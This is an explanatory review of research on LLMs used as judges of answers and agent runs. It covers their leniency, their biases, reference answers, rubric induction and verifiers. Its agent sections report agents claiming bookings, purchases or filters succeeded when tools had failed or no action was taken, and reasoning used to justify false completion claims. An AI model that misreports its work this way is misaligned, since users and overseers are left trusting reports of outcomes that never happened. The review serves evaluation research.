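Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a judge more to check but also more text that can sway its score. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges grade the same answers with and without the reasoning. The judges saw no reference answer. The answers came from Qwen3-8B, which got only 116 of 500 factual questions right. The paper reports each kind of judging error as a share of all 500 answers, and the table converts these shares into pass rates for wrong and right answers.

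| Judge | Wrong answers passed, without reasoning | Wrong answers passed, with reasoning | Right answers passed, without reasoning | Right answers passed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

The reasoning led the small judges to pass nearly every answer. It made Claude and DeepSeek stricter. Claude's false-pass rate fell from 29% to 8%, but it also failed 44% of the right answers. In one case, Qwen3-8B named the wrong woman as the girl in a Green Day video. Its reasoning started from a mistake about which album the song was on but was coherent from there, and weak judges accepted it.

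Reasoning adds information as well as fluent text, so Tu and colleagues also broke its flow by inserting four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. They left the answer unchanged. With the statements at the start of the reasoning, Qwen3-8B's overall pass rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0%, about the same as with no reasoning. GPT-4o's fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. The effect was smaller when the statements came at the end.

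This is good evidence that coherence affects verdicts when correctness is fixed, though a judge could also treat a sudden remark about the Earth's orbit as a sign that the writer is malfunctioning. The judges were still inaccurate when the flow was broken. DeepSeek passed only 1.0% of the answers, although 44.8% were right.

One could hide the reasoning from the judge for a factual question, but not for a mathematical proof, because the reasoning is what the judge has to grade. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) reported inflated grades when models from early 2025 marked olympiad proofs. They observed this in ordinary grading and did not vary the writing, so any of the four causes could explain the inflation. Tu and colleagues' mathematical tests provide little evidence about proofs, since they concerned only whether the final answer was right.

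### Expressions of doubt

Phrases such as "I think" and "probably" make an answer sound less confident without changing the fact it states. EMBER, a 2025 benchmark, showed that judges marked down correct answers containing such phrases, both when they scored answers one at a time and when they compared two.

*Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) repeated the test with 320 short factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a Hindi-English mix. Each question had a right and a wrong answer, both written in a confident and a hesitant version. The prompt for the judge, GPT-4o-mini, also included the reference answer.

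In a pilot with 80 items, the judge accepted 95% of the confident right answers and 60% of the hesitant ones. Datta and Baitalik traced at least part of this gap to unnatural or ambiguous Hindi. After they corrected the wording and built the full set of 5,120 items, the judge accepted 99.84% of the confident right answers and 99.92% of the hesitant ones. A badly built test can create a bias against hesitant answers, although the judge may also have “penalized” awkward phrasing itself in the pilot.

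The judge still preferred the confident answer when it compared two correct ones. It should have declared a tie, but it chose the confident answer in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs. When the confident answer was wrong and the hesitant one was right, it chose the confident one only twice.

GPT-4o-mini was shown the correct answer each time. A judge that doesn't know the answer may find two texts equally plausible, and a confident tone could then decide many more cases. This experiment did not test that, and it used only one judge, a small model from 2024.

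### One impression for several criteria

Stureborg and colleagues also looked for a halo effect. They asked GPT-4 to rate a summary's coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in a single reply. The correlation between its coherence and consistency ratings was 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human experts.

The human figure is probably a little too low as a standard, because experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency, and ratings that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything. Even allowing for this, the difference is very large. The order of the criteria also mattered. GPT-3.5's coherence ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.400 when coherence came first and at 0.368 when it came last.

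A halo effect can lower scores as easily as raise them. GPT-4 was stricter than the experts on consistency, so there is no sign in this dataset that good writing led it to overlook errors overall. A more direct test is to damage only one quality of a text and see which scores fall. Hu and colleagues did this in 2024 and, according to Li and colleagues' summary, found that LLM judges confused the criteria.

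### Errors the judge can't see

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an error that a judge cannot detect from the reply alone. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. A judge that was given only this careful, fluent reply flagged no errors in three separate runs. When it was also given the passages, it flagged that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

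In other cases, the judge cannot work out the answer itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* with 1,200 answers from six models, mostly to questions about business and finance. Experts marked each answer right or wrong, and the researchers recorded whether each judge had answered the question correctly itself. The table shows the judges' agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) on single answers, with and without a human-written reference answer. All the judges date from 2024.

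| Judge | Questions it solved, no reference | Questions it solved, with reference | Questions it failed, no reference | Questions it failed, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, every judge agreed less with the experts on questions it had itself answered incorrectly, and for most judges agreement on those questions was close to chance. Providing a reference restored much of the lost agreement. The small Qwen model with a reference agreed with the experts better than GPT-4o did without one. This is strong evidence that the judges graded poorly because they could not solve the questions, since the answers being graded stayed the same and only the judge's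 knowledge of the solution changed.

Kappa doesn't show whether a judge is too generous or too strict. In experiments covering three languages, Kranti and Vajjala (2026, *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*) found that judges tended to over-credit incorrect answers when they had no reference answer. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the verdicts, depending on the setting, and a comparison with a sample of human labels suggests that the changes were mostly improvements. The study varied whether the judge had a reference answer, but not how fluent the answers were.

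Failure to detect errors can't fully explain some judges' mistakes. A judge that misses the error when comparing two answers should still be right about half the time. Li and colleagues built 139 hard pairs without regard to which ones the judges got wrong, and in 39 of them the wrong answer contained an invented fact. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly only 26.9% of the time on these 39, well below half even allowing for the small sample. It favored the false answers, perhaps because invented details made them seem more specific. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 80.8% of the time.

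### A habit of approval

If judges accepted wrong answers only because they couldn't solve the questions, they would reliably reject wrong answers to questions they can solve. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven judges on three weaker models' answers to 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. It separated the questions each judge had solved from those it had failed. The table shows the range of the judges' scores, which appear to be the share of correct verdicts.

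| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the judge had solved | 0.90–0.97 | 0.46–0.75 |
| Questions the judge had failed | 0.60–0.85 | 0.30–0.51 |

Judges did better on questions they could solve themselves, but they still passed between a quarter and a half of the wrong answers to those questions. All eleven judges approved more answers than were right, by 11 to 22 percentage points on this exam. A judge that solved a question once might fail it on another attempt, which could explain some of the mistakes. It is unlikely to explain so many, because the judges rarely rejected right answers to these questions.

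The best-known evidence that LLM judges tend to approve what they grade comes from the National University of Singapore. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a 2025 study in which 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and judged one another's feedback. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. These figures must be averages, because Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share of any model. It also accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%.

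A judge with these two rates can look accurate, because it is right 89% of the time if 90% of the feedback is valid. A majority vote helps little, since most of the judges approve the same bad feedback. AICET had more success with a veto, which rejects feedback if at least 4 of the 14 judges object. The largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback was 14.8% with a majority vote and 2.8% with the veto.

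The Singapore study found that the judges graded leniently but doesn't explain why. The feedback was presumably fluent throughout, and the study didn't vary its fluency to test whether that affected the grades. The judges may also have missed some of the mistakes, although models that write good feedback on school programs should be able to recognise bad feedback.

Judges are similarly lenient when they score on a scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on answers to 5,000 prompts and found that ratings without a reference bunched near the top of the scale. But leniency varies by model. On the law exams in *LEXam* (2025), GPT-4o was the most generous of four judges, while Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were stricter.

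### When a reference answer helps

A reference helps most when a question has one correct answer, and Kumar and colleagues found that it improved the grading of such questions. For texts like news summaries, the judge needs the source instead. A reference summary alone was no better than showing the judge only the summary under review (a balanced accuracy of 0.552 against 0.565). Adding a reference summary to the original article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article, so the judge again raised many false complaints. It seems to have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors.

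A reference can also make a judge too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions on Korean law, the judge compared each answer with a short official one. It wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers, often because they included correct details that the official answer omitted, and wrongly passed only 0.9%. By contrast, in *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of how well models remember users, 21 of DeepSeek-R1's 96 errors as a judge were wrong answers that it marked correct despite having the reference.

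The reference answer has to be correct, and mistakes are easy to make. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 GPT-4-written references for the maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found 15 that were incorrect or inconsistent. When they gave judges deliberately false references, agreement with the experts fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 for no reference and 0.69 for a correct one. Asking the judge to write its own reference carries the same risk, because its answer will be wrong on the questions where it needs help. Having a person check a model's answer takes less work than writing one from scratch and works nearly as well. With GPT-4o references that experts had approved, agreement was 0.61.

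A judge may rely on knowledge from its training even when the prompt includes a reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and counted a verdict as correct if it followed the reference given. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 85.2%, compared with 49.3% for the version without reasoning. Larger models were not reliably better, and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

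The largest drop came when an answer matched the false reference and the judge rejected it anyway, so the judge mostly fails by being too strict. Many people would sympathise with it for rejecting an absurd answer about basic science. The strictness becomes a problem when the judge's knowledge is out of date, because it might then reject a new correct answer in favour of an old one.

This seems to contradict Krumdick and colleagues, who found that references helped GPT-4o most on questions it had got wrong, where the references conflicted with its own answers. The difference may depend on how confident the judge is in its answer. A basic scientific fact probably appears thousands of times in a model's training data, whereas its answer to a difficult accounting question may be little more than a guess. Krumdick and colleagues' references also included the full working, which showed why the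 judge's answer was wrong. Lee and colleagues found that most judges resisted plausible replacements less than random ones, which fits this explanation.

### Whether people make the same mistake

People may also give a fluent wrong answer more credit than it deserves, but none of these studies compared them with LLM judges directly by showing both the same wrong answers, with and without polish, and giving both the same information. Datta and Baitalik cite work from 2024 that found biases towards authority and attractive presentation in both people and LLM judges. The perplexity studies suggest that people's scores depend less on how predictable the text is, at least compared with those of 2023 judges.

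Human graders usually have advantages that a judge without a reference lacks. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), they received reference answers and explicit rules, such as rejecting "December" if the answer was "December 20". The finance professionals in Krumdick and colleagues' study had references and could look things up. Even so, all three annotations gave the same clear verdict for only 54% of the answers.

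People can differ widely over an answer that sounds right. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam essay that reached an acceptable conclusion but never cited the provision that decided the case. One examiner gave it 1 point for that reason, while the other two gave it 7 and 8. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro identified the omission but still gave it 5.5, and Gemini gave it 6.

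## Failed agent runs that judges pass

An agent's run gives a judge more to check than a written answer does, and the tool results often show when an action has failed. Judges still pass many failed runs. Quinn and colleagues describe one from τ-bench's airline tasks. An agent tried to book a flight, and the booking tool returned an error because the payment amount did not add up. The agent then told the customer that it had booked the flight, and a G-Eval-style judge passed the run with high confidence.

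### How an agent reports a success that never happened

A language model writes an agent's closing message, and nothing ensures that the message matches the database. The model has just worked through the usual steps of a booking, and such conversations normally end with a confirmation, so it presumably writes one even though the tool result a few lines earlier contradicts it.

Other runs fail without any error message. In one, the agent listed the customer's savings from downgrading some flights but never downgraded them. In another, it told the customer that a certificate was immediately available, although it had never verified the order. To catch failures like these, a judge has to detect that a tool call is missing, which is harder than detecting an error.

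*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this mismatch "false success" and measures how often it occurs on two agent benchmarks. The rate varied from 13% to 89% depending on the model. Reasoning models did no better. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate on one benchmark, at 79%, and tended to use its reasoning to justify the claim of completion instead of checking it. On the other benchmark, agents looked up information, changed nothing and said they had finished. Judges gave higher scores to runs whose closing messages claimed success, and they treated long, complicated sequences of actions as evidence that the agent had done the job.

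### Rewriting a rubric from the judge's mistakes

Quinn and colleagues tried to reduce false passes with RubricForge (August 2026), a method that induces a scoring rubric. They used 173 of the 220 τ-bench runs they collected, and about 15% of those 173 had succeeded according to the environment reward. The runs came from ReAct, an agent that follows a standard loop of reasoning and tool calls, and RSEA, a "self-evolving" agent that writes more elaborate text. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, powered both agents and served as the judge.

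The method needs runs with known outcomes. Quinn and colleagues used 85 for training, 26 for choosing among rubrics and 62 for the final test, with no task in more than one group. The search then repeats four steps:

1. The judge applies the current rubric to four training runs. The first rubric is a generic hand-written one.
2. A program picks out the runs where the verdict was wrong.
3. A model reads the rubric, these runs and their true outcomes, and writes a new rubric. Its instructions are to describe evidence visible in the run and not to mention the reward.
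4. The judge applies the new rubric to the 26 validation runs, and the program decides whether to keep it as a starting point for further changes.

After 208 verdicts, the best rubric matched 20 of the 26 validation outcomes, while the hand-written one matched 17. Quinn and colleagues then made no further changes to the best rubric. In the test, the judge read each run once and had no access to the database.

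The induced rubric has five criteria. The agent must authenticate the customer, find and verify the order, carry out the request with the customer's explicit confirmation, use its tools without errors, and communicate clearly. Anyone can read and edit these criteria, which is an advantage over changing a model's weights.

However, only four of the 26 validation runs had succeeded, so a rule that failed every run would have agreed with 22 outcomes, two more than the winning rubric. When most runs are failures, selecting rubrics by agreement favours any change that makes the judge stricter, even if it gets no better at telling good runs from bad ones.

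### Nine false passes or six

The table shows the results on the 62 test runs. AUC is the chance that the judge scores a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

| Rubric for Qwen2.5-7B | Successes passed (of 10) | Failures passed (of 52) | Share of all runs passed | Cohen's kappa | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 2 | 9 | 17.7% | 0.026 | 0.500 |
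| Induced | 2 | 6 | 12.9% | 0.092 | 0.485 |
| Hand-written, plus four labelled examples | 3 | 17 | 32.3% | −0.019 | 0.535 |

The induced rubric passed six failed runs and the hand-written rubric passed nine. That is a third fewer, though Quinn and colleagues describe the induced rubric as over-crediting failed runs "about half as often". The three runs that only the hand-written rubric passed were all airline runs, including the booking with the payment error.

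Three runs are too few to support a conclusion. All three favour the induced rubric, but an exact test gives a p-value of 0.25, and getting below 0.05 would have taken six runs that all favoured it. Quinn and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in agreement is not significant, but still treat the lower false-pass rate as their main finding.

Greater strictness alone could explain the result, even if the induced rubric were no better at detecting failed bookings. Nine of the hand-written rubric's 11 passes were false. If the induced rubric had turned three of the 11 into fails at random, all three would have been false passes with probability 9/11 × 8/10 × 7/9, or about 0.51.

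Neither rubric made the judge useful. With each one, the judge marked eight of the ten successful runs as failures, and its scores barely predicted the outcome, as measured by AUC. The induced rubric moved the judge's pass rate slightly further from the true rate of 16.1% because it removed some of the false passes that had been offsetting the false fails.

The four labelled examples almost doubled the false passes. Quinn and colleagues suggest that the examples made the judge more likely to pass fluent runs, but they didn't vary fluency to test this.

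### Does the rubric explain its verdicts?

Quinn and colleagues also value the induced rubric because it lets the judge identify the criterion that a run violated. The judge's verdict on the booking with the payment error was right, but the main criterion it cited was "Successful Authentication". The failure had nothing to do with the customer's identity, and the criterion on tool errors was the obvious choice. Anyone who relied on the explanation would look for the fault in the wrong place.

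In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had people check 1,004 errors that GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B had flagged as judges of τ-bench retail runs. Both judges are much larger than Quinn and colleagues' model. In 252 cases, about a quarter, the judge had found the right step but explained the error badly. In another 263, there was no error.

To find out which criteria mattered, Quinn and colleagues removed them one at a time. False passes rose from six to seven without the criterion on fulfilling the request, fell to five without the one on tool errors, and stayed at six without any one of the other three. Each change is a difference of only one agent run, so the experiment can't establish that one criterion drives the results.

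### Ranking and calibration on WebShop

RubricForge's second test used WebShop, a simulated online shop where a reward from 0 to 1 measures how well a purchase matches the request. The search induced a separate rubric for this test, which checks the search query, the product's attributes, the price and whether the agent completed the purchase. Of 47 failed runs, the judge passed 23 with the hand-written rubric and 22 with the induced one. The induced rubric corrected two false passes and introduced one.

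The partial rewards allow two further comparisons on 56 test runs. The induced rubric ranked the runs slightly better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.410 against 0.370. Quinn and colleagues report no significance test for this difference, which could easily be chance with so few runs.

The hand-written rubric was better calibrated, meaning that its scores were closer to the actual rewards. Its average error was 0.288, compared with 0.336 for the induced rubric. This was the only statistically significant difference between the two rubrics in the study (p = 0.0002). The induced rubric tended to produce extreme scores such as 0.2 and 1.0. Giving a 1.0 to a purchase worth 0.7 adds an error of 0.3, even if the judge ranks the purchase correctly.

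### Whether fluency fooled the judge

Quinn and colleagues conclude that the induced rubric helps most with fluent agents on hard tasks. The counts below follow from the rates they report for each group of failed τ-bench runs.

| Failed runs | Number | Passed with hand-written rubric | Passed with induced rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, both agents | 36 | 2 | 2 |
| Airline, RSEA (more elaborate text) | 8 | 3 | 1 |
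| Airline, ReAct (plainer text) | 8 | 4 | 3 |

The hand-written rubric passed three of RSEA's eight failures and four of ReAct's. If fluent text had caused the false passes, the rubric should have passed more of RSEA's failures than ReAct's. The payment-error booking, the clearest example of a confident false claim, also came from ReAct. The induced rubric did correct two of RSEA's runs and one of ReAct's, but that is a difference of one run.

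The type of task mattered much more. With the hand-written rubric, the judge passed 7 of 16 failed airline runs but only 2 of 36 failed retail runs. Airline tasks may be harder to check, or their failures may leave less evidence. The judge passed none of the 17 longest failed runs with either rubric, so length did not obviously help a failing agent.

The baseline was also a limited version of G-Eval that used a generic rubric in a single call, without probability weighting or generated steps for each criterion. Quinn and colleagues state that fine-tuned judges also over-credit fluent failures, but they didn't test any.

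A model that judges its own agent runs may overlook its own mistakes, but this is hard to measure. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that, across six judging methods, GPT-5-mini passed 23.3% of failed runs by agents from its own model family and 8.7% of other agents' failures. Other judges showed much of the same gap, which suggests that its family's failures were harder to spot. After accounting for this, GPT-5-mini's excess was 2.1 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was harsher on its own family than on others.

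### Larger judges and expert labels

Results from a 7-billion-parameter judge are a poor guide to what better models can do. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested larger judges on 1,302 runs by web agents, which do tasks such as shopping online and updating work schedules. Six experts labelled the runs, and two annotators agreed on 89.3% of the runs they both labelled. All the models are from early 2025 or before, so the results are dated.

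None of the 12 judges had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed had failed. The best judge, GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and passed 83.1% of the successful runs. Since about 27% of all runs had succeeded, these figures imply that GPT-4o also passed roughly 13% of the failed runs.

That is a little below the 17% for Quinn and colleagues' judge, which used a hand-written rubric, but of the two judges, GPT-4o found 83% of the successes and the small Qwen model found only 20%.

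Lù and colleagues describe failed runs that judges passed. In one, the task was to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart but never bought it, yet the judge stated that the agent had completed the purchase. In another, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim. These judges saw both the agent's reasoning and the final state of the page, so they had some evidence to check the claims against. The study of mobile agents found similar errors a year later. Some judges accepted a screen that resembled the right one, or missed a condition such as "cheapest".

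The benchmarks' own programmatic checks made the opposite mistake, failing 44% of the runs that experts considered successful, often because of harmless differences in wording. In one task, the agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that replied with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park failed because the program accepted only the park's name. Environment rewards based on such rules can therefore be wrong, and some of the judges' apparent false passes are correct.

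The table shows the success rates that each method reported.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Programmatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 38.0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 35.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 31.7% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.0% | 17.5% | 13.3% |

The judge overstated Qwen's success rate by 9.4 points but Llama's by only 0.5. According to the experts, GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 points higher than Qwen's. The judge put the gap at only 3.6 points, and the programmatic checks put Qwen ahead.

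Even expert labels are open to dispute. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), Rosset, Sharma and colleagues had an expert re-examine 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench annotators had labelled successful. Eight had failed by the new expert's standards. In one, the agent was asked to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

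### Microsoft's verifier

Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a judge for agents that operate a web browser. In their Universal Verifier (April 2026), a model writes a separate rubric for each task, following detailed instructions from a human expert. The weights stay unchanged, as they do in RubricForge, but a person revised the instructions over three weeks of experiments. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement in agreement with people to better rubrics. Their main rules were:

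- **Write the rubric before reading the run.** When a single call wrote and applied the rubric, the model chose criteria that suited what the agent had done.
- **Include only what the user asked for.** An early rubric for finding a concert and some songs by its performers also demanded ticket information and links. It failed a good run with 5 points out of 9. Without the invented demands, the run scored 5 out of 6 and passed.
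- **Penalise each mistake once.** One agent had to find the band member with the longest surname and report his net worth. It picked the wrong singer but looked up that singer's wealth correctly, so it lost points only for the first step.
- **Mark criteria that may not apply.** A criterion about the price of a window seat counts only if the flight exists.

Most of these rules prevent false fails, but the verifier also checks the agent's claims against screenshots to prevent false passes. It selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, then scores the rubric with and without them. In one run, this check showed that the agent had reported a 6.2% improvement when the page it had read gave 2.8%.

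The verifier also separates how well the agent worked from whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login wall can get full marks for its work, even though the task counts as a failure. A judge that gives only one score may over-credit such a run by treating a sensible effort as a success.

Rosset and colleagues compared their verifier with two older judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on runs by Fara-7B, a small browser agent. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 runs, and annotators managed by another company, Browserbase, labelled 106.

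| Judge | Model | Failures passed (140 runs) | Successes failed (140 runs) | Failures passed (106 runs) | Successes failed (106 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

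The Universal Verifier has by far the lowest false-pass rates, but it marks almost a third of successful runs as failures. It also required 65 model calls to judge a typical run with 47 screenshots, compared with one for Quinn and colleagues' judge.

Both sets of labels make the verifier look somewhat better than it is. Its developers used the 140 runs to improve it, so the 1% is probably too low. For the 106 runs, the annotators saw the verifier's verdict and reasoning before giving their final labels. When Rosset and colleagues used the annotators' earlier labels instead, the false-pass rate was still only 5%, but the verifier failed 62% of the runs that the annotators had passed.

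Annotators changed 34 verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure. Some had clearly given the agent too much credit at first. One annotator had passed a search for the cheapest certified Porsche 911 because the agent had set all the right filters, but then noticed a cheaper car in the results. People may over-credit a run that looks methodical, as LLM judges do. But a detailed argument for failure can also persuade someone whose first verdict was right, and the experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations for the changes.

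Rosset and colleagues' tests only partly support their claim that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design and not from a stronger model. With GPT-4o, the verifier still passed 36% of failures, not far below WebVoyager's 45% with the same model. With GPT-5.2 writing and applying the rubrics, it passed none. The choice of model therefore accounts for most of the fall in false passes. The design did improve overall agreement with people, raising Cohen's kappa from 0.31 to 0.53 with GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 also makes many fewer false fails with this design than in the older systems.

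A further test separated writing the rubric from applying it. With its own rubrics, o4-mini passed 15% of failed runs, compared with 7% when it used rubrics written by GPT-5.2. The same change barely helped GPT-4o, which went from 36% to 34%. A better rubric seems to help only a judge that is good enough to apply it. Newer models weren't always stricter. With its own rubrics, GPT-5.1 passed 17% of failed runs, more than the older GPT-5 at 5%.

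The choice of judge can change an agent's reported success rate. On the WebVoyager benchmark, Fara-7B's success rate was 74.6% under the original judge and 37.9% under the Universal Verifier. If the verifier's error rates from the 106 runs also apply to WebVoyager, correcting for them gives a true rate of about 49%.

### Letting the judge inspect the environment

A judge that reads only the trajectory has to infer whether a file or booking exists. In *AJ-Bench* (April 2026), Shi, Wang and colleagues tested judges that could check directly. They collected 516 runs on 155 tasks involving web search, files, databases and office documents. For files, databases and documents, they replayed each run to recreate its final state so the judge could open files or query the database. For search tasks, the judge could visit web pages.

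Access to the environment raised the judges' F1, which combines precision and the true-pass rate, from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5-mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. But a stronger model could make up for the lack of access. Gemini 3 Pro reached 75.1 from the trajectory alone, ahead of GPT-5-mini with tools.

The error rates show where the improvement came from. These are for DeepSeek-V3.2:

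| Task | Failures passed, without access | Failures passed, with access | Successes failed, without access | Successes failed, with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 44% | 41% | 30% | 17% |
| Deep web search | 21% | 36% | 49% | 17% |
| Files | 50% | 49% | 30% | 9% |
| Databases | 70% | 57% | 11% | 6% |
| PowerPoint | 11% | 11% | 54% | 21% |
| Word | 39% | 28% | 25% | 17% |
| Excel | 33% | 19% | 28% | 21% |

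Access cut DeepSeek's average false-fail rate across the seven types of task from 33% to 15%, but its false-pass rate only from 38% to 34%. Its false passes became more common on deep web searches. GPT-5-mini improved more evenly, and its average false-pass rate fell from 37% to 26%. The office results come from few runs (24 for Word, for example), but the file tasks had 129 runs, and DeepSeek still passed half of the failed ones.

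Judges can inspect the files and still be wrong. Shi and colleagues found that the judges' errors more often came from misreading what a tool returned or drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. Judges rarely chose the wrong tool. One task was to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, but the agent left one copy of each in place. The judge found the remaining copies and considered the correct reading of the instruction, but passed the run because the agent's interpretation was "defensible". In another case, the judge confirmed that a required file did not exist and reasoned that the agent had failed, but the system recorded a pass, perhaps because it parsed the judge's reply incorrectly.

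Inspection could still help with live systems, because looking up whether a refund exists doesn't issue another one. But the judge needs permission to read the records, and a later change may have overwritten the state the agent left.

### When a false pass costs more than a false fail

Quinn and colleagues argue that a false fail "merely costs a retry" and that a false pass is the worse error. If so, a rule that fails every run beats their induced rubric on their own 62 test runs. If each false pass carries a penalty of F and each false fail a penalty of M, the induced rubric's total penalty is 6F + 8M. Failing every run produces no false passes and ten false fails, for a total of 10M. The induced rubric is better only if 6F is less than 2M, so F must be less than a third of M.

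Nobody would use that rule, because an evaluation is useful only if it finds some successes. Wrongly failing a run therefore does harm beyond forcing a retry. Retrying doesn't solve the problem with this judge anyway, because only two of the eight runs it passed with the induced rubric had succeeded. If an agent retried until the judge passed a run, and the new runs were like the old ones, three quarters of the accepted runs would still be failures.

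A false pass is worse when someone will rely on the result and has no other way to check it. For example, a traveller who believes a flight is booked may not learn until they reach the airport that it wasn't. A false pass is also worse when a developer uses the verdict to decide whether to release an agent.

Similarly, developers sometimes train an agent on runs that a judge has marked successful. Lù and colleagues focus on precision for this reason, since at 70% precision, 30% of the agent's training examples would be failures. Wrongly rejecting a run usually loses only one example. The loss is greater if successes are rare, or if the judge keeps rejecting the same valid way of doing a task, because the agent may then never learn that method.

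In a live system, a false fail can do as much damage as a false pass. If an agent has issued a refund and the judge wrongly fails the run, an automatic retry may issue a second refund. The safe response is to check the records before retrying, which takes time or a human reviewer.

False fails also waste a lot of reviewing time when most runs succeed. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested judges that look for faults in agents' runs. A judge that assessed only the outcome wrongly flagged 33% of the clean runs. If 5 runs in 100 had a fault, this judge would flag about 31 of the 95 clean ones, so even if it caught every fault, about six in seven of the runs it flagged would be clean. Results varied widely among judges that went through the run step by step. One with 14 billion parameters flagged no clean runs, while one with 8 billion flagged all of them. Pisupati and colleagues' annotators needed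 about 20 minutes to check the flagged errors in one τ-bench run. At that pace, checking the 31 wrongly flagged runs would take more than ten hours.

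## Judges trained for grading

Fine-tuned judges, which have learned to grade from examples, are older than G-Eval. UniEval, G-Eval's strongest competitor in 2023, was a fine-tuned judge. After GPT-4 became a popular judge in 2023, several groups tried to get similar results from much smaller open models. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) explain in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that they did so because sending text to a company's model may expose private data, and because the model's opacity makes its scores hard to reproduce. A small model is also cheap to run.

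### Where the grades come from

A training example contains an instruction, one or two answers to it, and a grade, usually with an explanation. People can't easily write hundreds of thousands of grades, so most developers have a stronger model write them. The table describes four well-known judges from 2023, all now out of date.

| Judge | Starting model | Training examples | Source of the grades | What it does |
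|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | LLaMA 7B | 300,000 | GPT-3.5 | Picks the better of two answers |
| JudgeLM | Vicuna, 7B to 33B | 100,000 | GPT-4 | Scores two answers side by side |
| Auto-J | Llama 2 Chat 13B | 4,396 | GPT-4 | Compares two answers or scores one |
| Prometheus | Llama 2 Chat 7B and 13B | 100,000 | GPT-4 | Scores one answer against a rubric |

These details come from Gao and colleagues. Huang and colleagues instead list people as the source of Auto-J's grades, possibly because Auto-J's instructions came from datasets in which people had compared answers.

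Prometheus is the closest of the four to G-Eval because the user supplies the rubric. In an invented training example, the instruction is to reply to a customer whose parcel is late. The rubric is for empathy and describes what deserves each score. The example also contains a reference answer and the reply to grade, which apologises but blames the customer for the delay. Prometheus must learn to explain that the blame spoils the apology, then give a score of 2. The developers trained it on many different rubrics, hoping it would learn to apply new ones.

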